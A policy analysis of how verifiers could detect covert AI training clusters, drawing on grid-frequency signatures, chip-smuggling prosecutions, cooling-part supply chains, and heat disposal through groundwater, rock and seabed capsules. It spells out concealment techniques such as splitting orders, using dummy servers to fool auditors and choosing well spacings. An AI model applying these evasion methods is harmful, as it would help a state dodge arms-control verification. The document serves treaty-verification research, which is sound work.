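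A distant observer has a much harder task. Changes in demand slightly alter the frequency of the whole grid, which sensors hundreds of kilometres away can measure. Suppose a 10 MW cluster swings by 5 MW on a grid with 500 gigawatts of running generators, and their rotating parts store energy equal to four seconds of output. In half a second, before power stations respond, the swing would change a 60 Hz frequency by:

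60 × 5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 500,000) × 0.5 = about 0.00004 Hz

Normal variation in the grid's frequency is hundreds of times larger than the change a cluster would cause. A long recording can reveal a regular signal beneath that noise, but the signal from training is irregular because steps vary in length and jobs stop and restart. Even if an observer found the pattern, the grid's frequency alone would not locate the cluster. Sensors on nearby power lines would have a better chance, though many other machines also cause small changes there. Whether intelligence agencies can detect AI clusters this way is unknown.

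Smoothing makes a training cluster harder to identify because it removes the power swings that distinguish the cluster from a smelter or any other constant load. An operator can justify smoothing as ordinary equipment protection. A site that generates its own power off the grid sends no swings into the grid, but it may need more batteries because gas turbines respond poorly to rapid changes in load.

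### The same supply for denser racks

The turbines, fuel and grid connection a site needs depend on its facility power. In the earlier comparison of four ways to build 10,000 H100-equivalents, the air-cooled B200 site needed 11.1 MW and the NVL72 site 10.4 MW. One 12 MW turbine could supply either, so the denser rack would not reduce the number of turbines. The site with older H100 chips needed 18.5 MW and would need two turbines.

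The swings also depend mainly on how many chips work in step and how much their power changes, not on how closely the chips are packed. A dense Nvidia rack comes with smoothing capacitors, but an operator could install batteries to do the same job for air-cooled servers.

Higher density does make the power equipment look larger beside the building. The NVL72 hall in that comparison was less than half the size of the B200 hall but would need similar transformers and fuel supplies. A turbine and its fuel equipment would look more out of place beside the smaller hall, unless the operator put the racks in a larger building or the generator somewhere else, as xAI did.

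xAI's expansion plans show the same thing on a much larger scale. Broadband Breakfast quotes a SpaceX prospectus that expects at least 220,000 more GB300 chips and over 400 MW of additional "compute power". That is about 1.8 kW per chip, the same as HPE's rating of 132 kW for a rack of 72. Musk has since said that another building, nicknamed Minihard, will have the same number of chips as one called Macroharder in a "much denser configuration". If its chips draw the same power, Minihard will also need about 400 MW for its computers, equal to the full output of eight converted jet engines or 34 of the turbines first photographed in Memphis.

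## Smuggled servers and the trade in cooling parts

Before a covert cluster can draw power or release heat, its operator has to obtain computers and the equipment to cool them. The best evidence on whether outsiders would notice these purchases comes from American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have had to deceive manufacturers, auditors and customs officers, the same kinds of people a treaty verifier would depend on.

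### What smugglers moved and how investigators found out

The largest case involves Supermicro servers. In March 2026, the Justice Department accused company co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two associates of selling about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. The indictment mentions B200, H100 and H200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Makers normally sell these chips in eight-chip servers, whereas the NVL72 uses the GB200.

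Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the front company's purchases at about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At roughly $300,000 each, that would be about 1,700 servers.

Supermicro's compliance staff had noticed the growing orders, stopped shipments and begun audits. The defendants allegedly responded by using a "friendly" auditor and thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that one audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers. That December, surveillance cameras filmed the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection.

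Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges. The third man is still at large. Supermicro stresses in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company.

The auditors inspected boxes and labels, which are easy to fake. If 2,107 servers had been running, they would have drawn 21 to 30 MW. An auditor who asked to see the machines working, or for an electricity bill, would have been much harder to fool, although the buyer could have claimed the servers were still in storage.

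A second case, Operation Gatekeeper, involved GPUs. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says a Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million in H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Both pleaded guilty. In a related scheme, workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators traced over $50 million in wire transfers from China. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the Houston case as having reached China.

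Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. In one order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice then emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors traced the shipments through bank records and emails. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

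Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which four people allegedly exported Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s, an older chip, in that case, and EconoTimes reports that the supposed buyer was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips in California and send them through Thailand. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China.

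Journalists found other suspected diversions. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all be in China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none are.

The table shows the rated power of the servers in each case, based on the ratings in earlier sections and eight chips per server. Lui's row is only a rough guide because it treats all of the $300 million as spent on H100 servers, at the same price per server as the 27, although he also shipped some A100s.

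| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers sold to the front company | 80,000 | 141,000 | 120 MW |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 | 111,000 | 84 MW |
| Lui, whole scheme | 8,500 | 8,500 | 11 MW |
| Hao Global, chips believed to have arrived | 1,776 | 1,776 | 2.3 MW |
| Taiwan, servers that allegedly arrived | 592 | 1,350 | 1.1 MW |

The hardware in the Supermicro case alone would be enough for 14 covert clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Investigators in these cases relied on payments, emails, audits and inventories. None of them started from a building's heat, its cooling equipment or a purchase of cooling parts.

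They were also slow. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants about ten months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, and Lui about two years after most of his. A covert cluster might need only a month for a large training run. Late discovery would still help against a cluster that runs for years, especially since catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments, as Epoch AI points out.

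### Are racks harder to smuggle than servers?

Nvidia has often cited the size of its hardware as a reason to doubt stories of smuggling. When Anthropic warned of smuggling in 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed its "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has made a similar point, saying that GB200 systems weigh "two tons".

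Ten air-cooled B200 servers provide as much computing as one NVL72 rack. At about 140 kg each, they weigh about 1.4 tonnes in total, almost exactly the same as the rack, and freight companies handle pallets that heavy every day. The servers are easier to smuggle mainly because a smuggler can divide them among several lorries, buyers and customs declarations. The rack's trays also slide out, but they are useful only with the rest of the rack.

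Installation is a bigger obstacle. Eight-GPU servers fit in many existing data centers, but an NVL72 needs a specially prepared room. Repairs also require people who know the system. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* reports Nvidia's argument that building data centers from smuggled products makes no technical or financial sense, because Nvidia doesn't support those products. The black market has partly solved that problem for ordinary servers. DigiTimes, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese vendors openly advertised B200 servers with testing and after-sales service. They charged $420,000 to $490,000 for a set of eight chips, about 50% above the usual price. It is unclear whether they could service an NVL72, but Chinese companies have experience with liquid cooling, so a government could probably find the engineers.

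The most direct evidence of what smugglers prefer comes from The Information's report on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Six unnamed sources said the company had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through phantom data centers. According to a summary of the report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, shell companies set up real data centers in Southeast Asia, waited for the server makers' inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and took it to China in suitcases. The sources said smugglers preferred eight-GPU servers to the NVL72 because they were smaller and easier to hide. Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about such sites.

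A complete server is too heavy for a suitcase, so the couriers could have carried only parts of one, such as the GPUs. The claim about preference is more believable because it fits the court cases, which mention servers and GPUs but no NVL72s. Some of those cases predate the NVL72, so its absence from them is weak evidence. The Taiwanese case is better evidence because the smugglers chose B300 servers when racks with the same generation of chip were on sale.

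Reports of whole racks in China are poorly supported. Zuhair claims in *NVIDIA’s GB200 “AI Servers” Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China* that GB200 systems arrived there. But the claim draws on reporting of $1 billion in smuggled hardware, which matches the Financial Times investigation, and DigiTimes says the "racks" in that investigation each held eight B200s. Megaspeed may be an exception because it owned racks as well as servers, and some of those racks may be among its missing hardware.

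One Chinese company got access to 32 NVL72 racks without moving them. An Indonesian telecoms operator bought the racks, which hold 2,304 GPUs, and rented out their computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. American rules generally allow this. A verifier could easily find the racks, which draw about 4 MW at a known address, but would have to ask who was using them.

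So racks are probably harder to divert, at least for private smugglers. This does not help much in finding covert clusters, because a violator who can't get racks can use air-cooled servers instead. Some makers sell liquid-cooled eight-GPU servers, but a smuggler can avoid those. A search for liquid-cooling parts would therefore miss most of the hardware that smugglers are known to favour.

### The parts of a liquid-cooled hall

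A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 55 NVL72 racks. The table lists roughly how many cooling parts those racks need, along with some of the main makers. The low figure for cold plates applies if one plate covers a CPU and its two GPUs, and the high figure applies if each chip has its own.

| Part | Number needed | Makers include | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDUs | 7 | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, nVent, Delta Electronics, Envicool | Supercomputers, some cryptocurrency mines |
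| Cold plates | 2,000–6,000 | Asia Vital Components, Auras, Cooler Master, Boyd, Envicool | Lasers, radar, electric vehicles, power electronics |
| Manifolds | 110 | Many of the same companies, or a metal workshop | Any system that divides a flow of liquid |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | 3,000 pairs | Stäubli, Parker Hannifin, CPC, Danfoss, Envicool | Medical devices, factory machinery |

Envicool, a Chinese company based in Shenzhen, supplies all four parts. Another Chinese firm, Goaland, built its business on cooling the electronics in high-voltage power lines before it moved into data centers. A Chinese operator could therefore buy all of these parts domestically, and those purchases would not appear in foreign customs records.

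The couplings are the hardest parts to make well, because they must open and close without leaking near expensive electronics. But they are small and cheap, and factories use many similar ones. A verifier who tracked them would also learn little about where the computers ended up, because suppliers deliver the couplings, cold plates and manifolds to server factories, which install them before shipping the racks.

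CDUs are better candidates. The cluster needs only seven, each is the size of a cabinet, and the maker often delivers it to the site and sends engineers to start it up. An agreement could require makers to report the address of every unit above, say, 500 kW.

A determined state could get around such a rule. The essential parts of a CDU are pumps, filters, controls and a heat exchanger, all of which factories and district-heating companies buy. A competent engineering firm could assemble a cruder unit from these parts. The operator could also use several small CDUs below the reporting limit, or the liquid-to-air units that Supermicro sells for sites without a water supply.

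Tracking these parts would be less useful than tracking the chips, because no workshop can make a substitute for the chips. Yet Epoch AI guesses, partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that journalists and authorities detect only about a quarter of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. If this many chips go undetected despite licences and serial numbers, a verifier should expect to miss a larger share of the pumps and pipes.

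### When an unusual purchase becomes normal

When almost all AI servers were air-cooled, the likely buyers of seven large CDUs were supercomputer centers and a few others. Now any company building a modern data center might place the same order.

Epoch AI's totals for the world's AI chips give a rough measure of this dilution. They rose by about 5.2 million H100-equivalents between November 2025 and the end of March 2026, though revisions to the estimates may account for some of the increase. If a share *s* of the new hardware consisted of NVL72s, and each CDU served eight racks, the number of CDUs sold for it would be:

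CDUs = *s* × 5,200,000 ÷ (182 × 8)

Buyers would have needed about 180 CDUs if *s* were 5%, and about 1,800 if it were 50%. The covert cluster's seven would be 4% of the first total and 0.4% of the second. The true share is unknown but rising, because Nvidia's newest racks and Huawei's newest cabinets both use liquid cooling. As it rises, sales to cloud companies, universities and declared AI developers would hide the covert order among thousands of others.

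China, where many people would expect a hidden cluster, already has a large legitimate market for cooling parts. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a June 2025 report by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, used open sources to identify 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organisations. The number of announced sites and the number of operating sites each more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The report also identified 318 Chinese organisations with direct ties to the sites as owners, operators or technology suppliers. A verifier would have to check purchases by all of these organisations and by the server makers that buy cooling parts in bulk.

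### Quantity and address

Dilution matters less if the verifier matches each delivery against the list of declared sites and checks whether the quantity fits the site.

In the OBON case, American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the company lacked the roughly 100 MW of data center space its servers needed, according to Engadget. That figure is consistent with the server ratings, which imply that 40,000 B200s and 40,000 H100s would draw about 120 MW. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a buyer needing 100 MW should have attracted attention there, though it might not have in Texas.

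Nvidia disagrees that this was a warning sign, saying that a start-up may buy servers first and use them to raise money for data center space. That is a fair explanation for a delay of a few months. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so it would be hard to explain why a buyer with $2.5 billion worth of servers still had no data center space after a year.

Prosecutors say the people accused in the Supermicro case produced false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough space, so the accused apparently knew that capacity mattered. The address on an order is therefore useful only if somebody visits it, and the dummy servers show that even a visit may fail unless the inspector tests the machines.

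Buyers can also hide how many chips they are acquiring by splitting their orders. One Chinese broker's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to Epoch AI. Another vendor described companies that ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. An air-cooled cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 4,400 B200s, which a violator could collect in 18 orders of 250.

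An operator with a large declared site could hide the cooling equipment more easily. A data center with 1,530 NVL72 racks, like xAI's Colossus 2 in its early stage, needs about 190 large CDUs. Seven more would look like a small reserve of spares, and a lorry could take them to a covert site later. Inspectors would notice only if they counted the CDUs in the declared halls. A national account that balanced sales against declared equipment would also need to be very accurate. If makers had sold 1,800 CDUs and 2% were missing from the records, those 36 would be enough for five covert clusters.

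The list of declared sites also has to be complete. Strider and SCSP found 207 sites, but a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 built or planned by mid-2024, so even a careful search of open sources seems to have missed at least one site in six. Without mandatory declarations, many deliveries to unknown addresses would turn out to be for ordinary data centers.

Knowing a data center's location does not establish where its chips came from. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the plans did not explain how the operators would obtain the chips. Outsiders knew the quantity and the sites in advance but could not identify a supplier. If the chips were spread evenly, each site would have about 2,900, in servers drawing a total of 3.8 MW.

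In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved part of this check to before shipment. EconoTimes reports that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Lui and OBON both relied on countries in that group. Officials will now be able to compare a buyer's order with its buildings before the servers leave, but the rule does not cover cooling equipment.

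### Reports from suppliers

Baker lists procurement monitoring, human sources and intelligence sharing among the methods that can reveal undeclared nuclear activity. For AI, he treats efforts to move chips to an undeclared location separately from efforts to run them there. Records from chip makers and shippers could help detect the movement of chips, while records from makers of power and cooling equipment could help detect their use. The smuggling cases suggest that chip and shipping records deserve far more effort than power and cooling records.

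He also recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can expand quickly. In nuclear arms control, the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. For cooling equipment, this would mean registering large CDUs while most buyers have nothing to hide. A verifier who started registering them only after an agreement was signed would have no record of the units already in warehouses.

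Baker and colleagues rely less on records. They list six layers of verification, each of which could confirm compliance on its own if fully built. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. These need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are.

The Supermicro case supports both caution about company records and interest in people as sources. A senior executive of the supplier allegedly helped remove holds on shipments, so a verifier who relied on the company's sales reports could have received false ones. But the scheme also needed brokers, warehouse workers, auditors and the buyer's managers. Sun, who prosecutors say handled the dummy servers himself, has agreed to give them information and testify if they ask. A government hiding its own cluster could protect or threaten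 such people in ways that a private smuggler cannot, so verifiers could not count on anyone talking.

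## A reactor cooled by groundwater: the closest study of hidden heat

Smugglers can pack servers in unmarked boxes, but once the servers are running, the operator has to remove their heat. Sending it into the ground or the sea would avoid the need for outdoor cooling equipment that satellites could photograph.

The closest published study of this idea is about a nuclear reactor. *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* (Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a small reactor could take cold groundwater from one well and return it, heated, through another, and how inspectors might notice. The researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, were worried about a state secretly making plutonium. They considered reactors producing 10 to 30 MW of heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents releases a similar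 amount, 10 to 24 MW across the four ways of building it, but at a much lower temperature. Nobody has confirmed that such a reactor exists, and the researchers call their study preliminary.

### Kurchatov's lake

Soviet planners worried about visible cooling from the start of their nuclear programme. In a November 1945 letter quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief in charge, about where to build Mayak, the first Soviet plutonium complex. Kurchatov warned that water in cooling towers would reach about 80 °C and that the steam, especially in winter, would "compromise the concealment". A lake could take the heat without towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape,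 so this one would be hard to identify. His argument prevailed, and the government built Mayak beside Lake Kyzyltash.

American intelligence eventually identified Mayak despite the lake. By 1965, Bukharin reports, it had correctly identified every Soviet centre that made plutonium or enriched uranium, including Zheleznogorsk, where the nuclear facilities were inside a mountain. Zheleznogorsk held more than 27,000 prisoners in 1953, a workforce that few covert projects could hide and far larger than a 10 MW cluster would need.

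American analysts did worse at judging what happened inside the buildings they had found. Photographs and studies of the electricity grid let them estimate how much power Soviet enrichment plants used, but not how efficiently the plants used it. In 1964 they thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union was enriching much uranium with centrifuges, which need far less power than the older method. Soviet engineers finished an industrial centrifuge plant that year. A verifier who knew how much power a data center used but not which chips it had could make a similar mistake.

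### Two wells and two formulas

Groundwater fills the pores and cracks of underground layers called aquifers and flows slowly through them. Kim and colleagues studied a scheme in which a pump lifts water from one well, the water absorbs the reactor's heat, and a second well returns the water to the aquifer farther downstream. The groundwater flow then carries the warm water away from the first well.

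The formula for airflow through a rack also gives the water flow the reactor needs, with water's density and specific heat in place of air's. For 30 MW of heat and a rise of 10 °C, the reactor needs 62,000 cubic metres of water a day. With a rise of 70 °C, it needs only 8,900, which a single well about half a metre across can supply. The researchers assume groundwater at 20 °C, so with the 70 °C rise the water returns to the aquifer at 90 °C.

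The other formula gives the distance between the wells. If they are too close, heated water finds its way back to the first well and the cooling gradually fails:

minimum separation = 2 × flow ÷ (π × aquifer thickness × hydraulic conductivity × hydraulic gradient)

Hydraulic conductivity measures how easily water passes through the rock, and the hydraulic gradient is the slope that drives the flow. Multiplied by the aquifer's thickness, they give the natural flow through each metre of its width. A stronger flow carries heat away faster, so the wells can be closer together. In the study's "typical" aquifer, thickness times conductivity is 0.001 square metres a second and the gradient is 1 in 100. For 30 MW and a rise of 70 °C, the flow is 0.102 cubic metres a second:

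2 × 0.102 ÷ (3.14 × 0.001 × 0.01) = about 6,500 metres

The separation needed depends heavily on geology, because conductivity varies by several orders of magnitude between kinds of rock. Kim and colleagues find that 500 metres could be enough in suitable gravel, sand or limestone. Wells 6.5 km apart would be harder for an analyst to connect with the reactor, but laying a pipe that long would create a visible construction site.

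### The formulas applied to a data center

Coolant leaves a rack of chips far cooler than it leaves a reactor, so it cannot heat groundwater by 70 °C. A rise of about 10 °C is closer to existing practice. The table assumes that all of a data center's power ends up as heat in the groundwater, that the aquifer is the study's typical one, and that the system runs indefinitely.

| Source of heat | Temperature rise | Water per day | Minimum well separation |
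|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 30 MW | 70 °C | 8,900 m³ | 6.5 km |
| Reactor, 30 MW | 10 °C | 62,000 m³ | 46 km |
| Data center, 10 MW | 10 °C | 21,000 m³ | 15 km |
| Data center, 1 MW | 10 °C | 2,100 m³ | 1.5 km |

For the same heat, cutting the temperature rise from 70 to 10 °C multiplies both the water needed and the separation by seven. A 10 MW data center would therefore need more than twice as much water as a reactor that produces three times as much heat. The data center's 21,000 cubic metres a day would supply about 140,000 people at 150 litres each, although the operator would return all of it to the aquifer.

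These figures probably overstate the difficulty for a violator. Nvidia's newest racks can return coolant at about 55 °C, so a rise of 30 °C is physically possible, and it would cut the water needed and the well separation to a third. The separation formula is also for wells that run forever, while a large training run may take a month. In that time a 10 MW site would inject about 620,000 cubic metres of water. Ignoring natural flow, the method in the study's supplement gives a warmed zone about 170 metres across in a limestone aquifer 50 metres thick. The run could finish before the heat reached a well much nearer than 15 km, so a verifier should not rule out a site because its geology does not satisfy the formula.

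One supercomputer is already cooled with groundwater. CSIRO's *The science*, from Australia's national science agency, says the Pawsey Centre in Perth draws water at about 21 °C from wells roughly 100 metres deep and returns it at about 30 °C "slightly downstream". The agency expected the system to save 14.5 million litres of water in two years compared with cooling towers. By Nvidia's figure for how much water towers use, that saving corresponds to only about 0.7 MW of heat. Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *groundwater cooling system* adds that separate bores inject cold water to protect the aquifer, and that the system can be expanded as hardware is added. Pawsey shows that the method works at under a megawatt, but the case for using it at 10 MW is based only on calculation.

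CSIRO lists low noise and low visual impact among the advantages, and both would make a covert site harder to notice. The project needed a feasibility study and approval from the state's water department. Those records would help a verifier in an open country, but a government hiding a cluster could withhold them.

### Signs above the wells

Wellheads are the most direct sign of groundwater cooling, but farms, factories and towns have wells too, and an operator can put a wellhead inside a building. Drilling is easier to see because it needs a rig and often brings water to the surface. Crews also have to return because wells clog, especially those that inject water. If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, a 10 MW data center would need two or three supply wells of the size in the study, plus wells to return the water, so it would need more drilling than the reactor did.

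The ground may move, and in dry places radar satellites can measure changes in height of about a millimetre by comparing images from successive passes. Kim and colleagues note that satellites have detected such movement at geothermal sites. But wells that return as much water as they take disturb the aquifer less, so the ground may barely move. For the same reason, they tend to cause fewer earthquakes that people can feel, and analysts may not be able to tell small earthquakes from natural tremors.

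Pumping also lowers the water level around a supply well. Neighbours who use the same aquifer could notice the water dropping in their own wells, particularly in a drought.

Chemical changes are likely to be slight, because the groundwater passes through a heat exchanger and stays separate from the coolant. It may still lose dissolved gas or pick up chemicals the operator adds to prevent corrosion. Warm water can release pollutants from the rock or leave mineral stains where it reaches the surface. Inspectors could test the groundwater at a reactor for leaked radioactive material, but a data center produces none.

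If its supply well failed, a reactor might also give off a visible plume of steam, a sign that a data center lacks. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% of its full output, so the operator might have to boil off stored water to protect the core. The study's supplement estimates that a 30 MW reactor would boil away about 30 cubic metres in the first week. A data center would not need this emergency cooling, because its operator could switch the computers off.

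Warm ground is a weak clue too. Kim and colleagues estimate that three or four metres of limestone would hide 90 °C water from a thermal satellite, although their simple model is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Water from a data center might be at 30 °C and 100 metres down, so even the sharper thermal cameras now in orbit would almost certainly miss it.

The heat may eventually surface at a spring. In one limestone aquifer in the study, groundwater moves about 0.7 km a year, and heat typically travels three to five times more slowly. A spring one kilometre downstream would start to warm after roughly four to seven years. Inspectors with temperature sensors in springs and wells might then distinguish that warming from the effects of weather and seasons. This could expose a cluster that had run for years or provide evidence of an old violation, but far too late to stop a training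 run.

Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors may have to visit a site to be sure. Before that, analysts can narrow the search to places with suitable aquifers and infrastructure.

### Halls in rock

Building underground hides the hall, but operators still have to remove its heat. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025), a trade overview, describes a facility in the bedrock under Helsinki whose waste heat warms thousands of homes. If each home needs 1 kW on average, 3,000 homes would absorb 3 MW. The overview also reports that American developers are turning old mines and bunkers into "naturally cool" data centers.

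That natural coolness would not last long at 10 MW, because heat moves slowly through rock. Given the limestone properties in Kim and colleagues' supplement, walls held 10 °C above their original temperature for a month would need an area of nearly 600,000 square metres, about 80 football pitches, to absorb the heat. An operator with less wall than that has to send the heat out through ventilation shafts, a heating network, wells or a pipe to a river, lake or sea. Inspectors who suspect a tunnel can therefore look for where warm air or water comes out.

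Dense racks give a violator a clear advantage underground, because every extra square metre of floor means more digging. With five-metre ceilings, building the 580-square-metre NVL72 hall in the four-way comparison means removing about 7,000 tonnes of rock, or 240 loads for a 30-tonne lorry. The air-cooled B200 hall requires 570 loads and the H100 hall about 1,000. Access tunnels and rooms for electrical equipment would add to each figure. The advantage disappears if the operator uses an existing mine with plenty of space.

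Governments already use geophysical sensing to detect underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to look for data centers. Seismometers can pick up blasting and tunnelling machines. An empty chamber slightly weakens gravity above it, and a chamber full of cables changes the ground's electrical and magnetic properties.

Dense racks also weaken the gravity signal. If the centre of the NVL72 chamber were 50 metres down, gravity directly above it would be lower by about two parts in 100 million, which is close to the smallest change a careful field survey can detect. At 100 metres the change would be a quarter of that. The larger H100 chamber would give a signal about four times as strong at either depth. In each case a surveyor would have to stand almost on top of the chamber, so the method is useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country.

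An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested the kind of vibration sensors that Koopmanschap and Barten would use to confirm a suspected site. The Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* reports that researchers recorded the fans and pumps at a research reactor's cooling tower. The sensors stood about 50 metres from the reactor and collected data for a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Researchers studying seismo-acoustic data application for nuclear nonproliferation*. A site cooled by groundwater would have pumps but no cooling-tower fans to record, and few states hiding a cluster would let inspectors leave sensors 50 metres away.

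A violator might also build a hidden cluster under a data center it has declared, where extra power and cooling would attract less attention. Baker and colleagues propose checking for this as nuclear inspectors do, by comparing the building with its design documents to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

### Capsules on the seabed

The sea can absorb far more heat than an aquifer. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reviews the few underwater data centers that companies have built or announced. Microsoft's Project Natick put a sealed steel capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander has placed capsules off Hainan, though their power is unclear, and runs a partly submerged site near Shanghai. The table compares the undersea sites whose power is known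 with Perth and Helsinki.

| Site | Power | Where the heat goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawsey Centre, Perth | About 0.7 MW (inferred) | Aquifer | In use |
| Bedrock facility, Helsinki | A few megawatts (inferred) | Homes | In use |
| Project Natick, Orkney | 0.24 MW | Sea | Ended in 2020 |
| Highlander, Shanghai | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned | Sea | Operating since May 2026 |
| Subsea Cloud, Washington State | About 1 MW | Sea | Announced, operation unconfirmed |

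All of these are well below 10 MW, the level at which satellites reliably find ordinary data centers. A 10 MW cluster would need 42 capsules with the same power as Natick's.

Teague and colleagues examine a much larger project, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents that would draw 150 to 200 MW. They think power cables and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not, because nobody can replace a faulty part until a ship raises the capsule. Their main evidence is Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 3,960 Blackwell chips would have about two interruptions a day.

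The comparison may overstate how much repairs would hinder a small cluster. Meta reports that staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the other interruptions. Faulty parts would still accumulate underwater, but an operator with some spare chips might keep the cluster running for a month.

Thermal images are unlikely to reveal a running capsule unless the water is shallow and calm. Teague and colleagues consider underwater microphones slightly more promising, although analysts would struggle to identify the source of a sound. Analysts have the best chance of detecting a capsule during construction. Building large pressure-resistant capsules requires the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Of the world's approximately 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. These ships broadcast their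 positions, so analysts can follow them. A navy could switch off its transponders, but satellites could still photograph the ships at work.

Teague and colleagues judge that a violator is less likely to build underwater than to build underground or disguise a site as an ordinary industrial building. The economics support this judgment, since Microsoft formally ended Natick in 2024 and most other underwater projects are small or unproven.

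### Heat that is already in water

A liquid-cooled hall already delivers most of its heat in water, the form in which aquifers, rivers and the sea take it most easily. Its operator can cool the building's water loop with a heat exchanger fed by a well or a river instead of with a dry cooler. In an air-cooled hall, the heat has to pass from the chips to the air and then to the water. Each transfer needs a temperature difference, so the water usually leaves cooler, and the operator needs more of it to carry the same heat.

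Liquid cooling makes it easier to move a cluster's heat into groundwater, but it isn't required. Natick's capsule used fans to move heat from its servers to pipes of seawater, and an operator with air-cooled B200 servers could do the same on land. GB200 racks are liquid-cooled but still release some heat into the room's air, so the operator would also need some equipment to move that heat into the water. Vera Rubin racks nearly eliminate this step.

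Coolant temperature matters more than rack density. Warm water makes a bank of dry coolers brighter in infrared images, but it reduces the number of wells an operator needs to send the heat underground. Sending the heat underground does not reduce the electricity the computers use. If a verifier had power records showing 10 MW going into a building day and night, the lack of cooling equipment outside would itself be a reason to inspect it.
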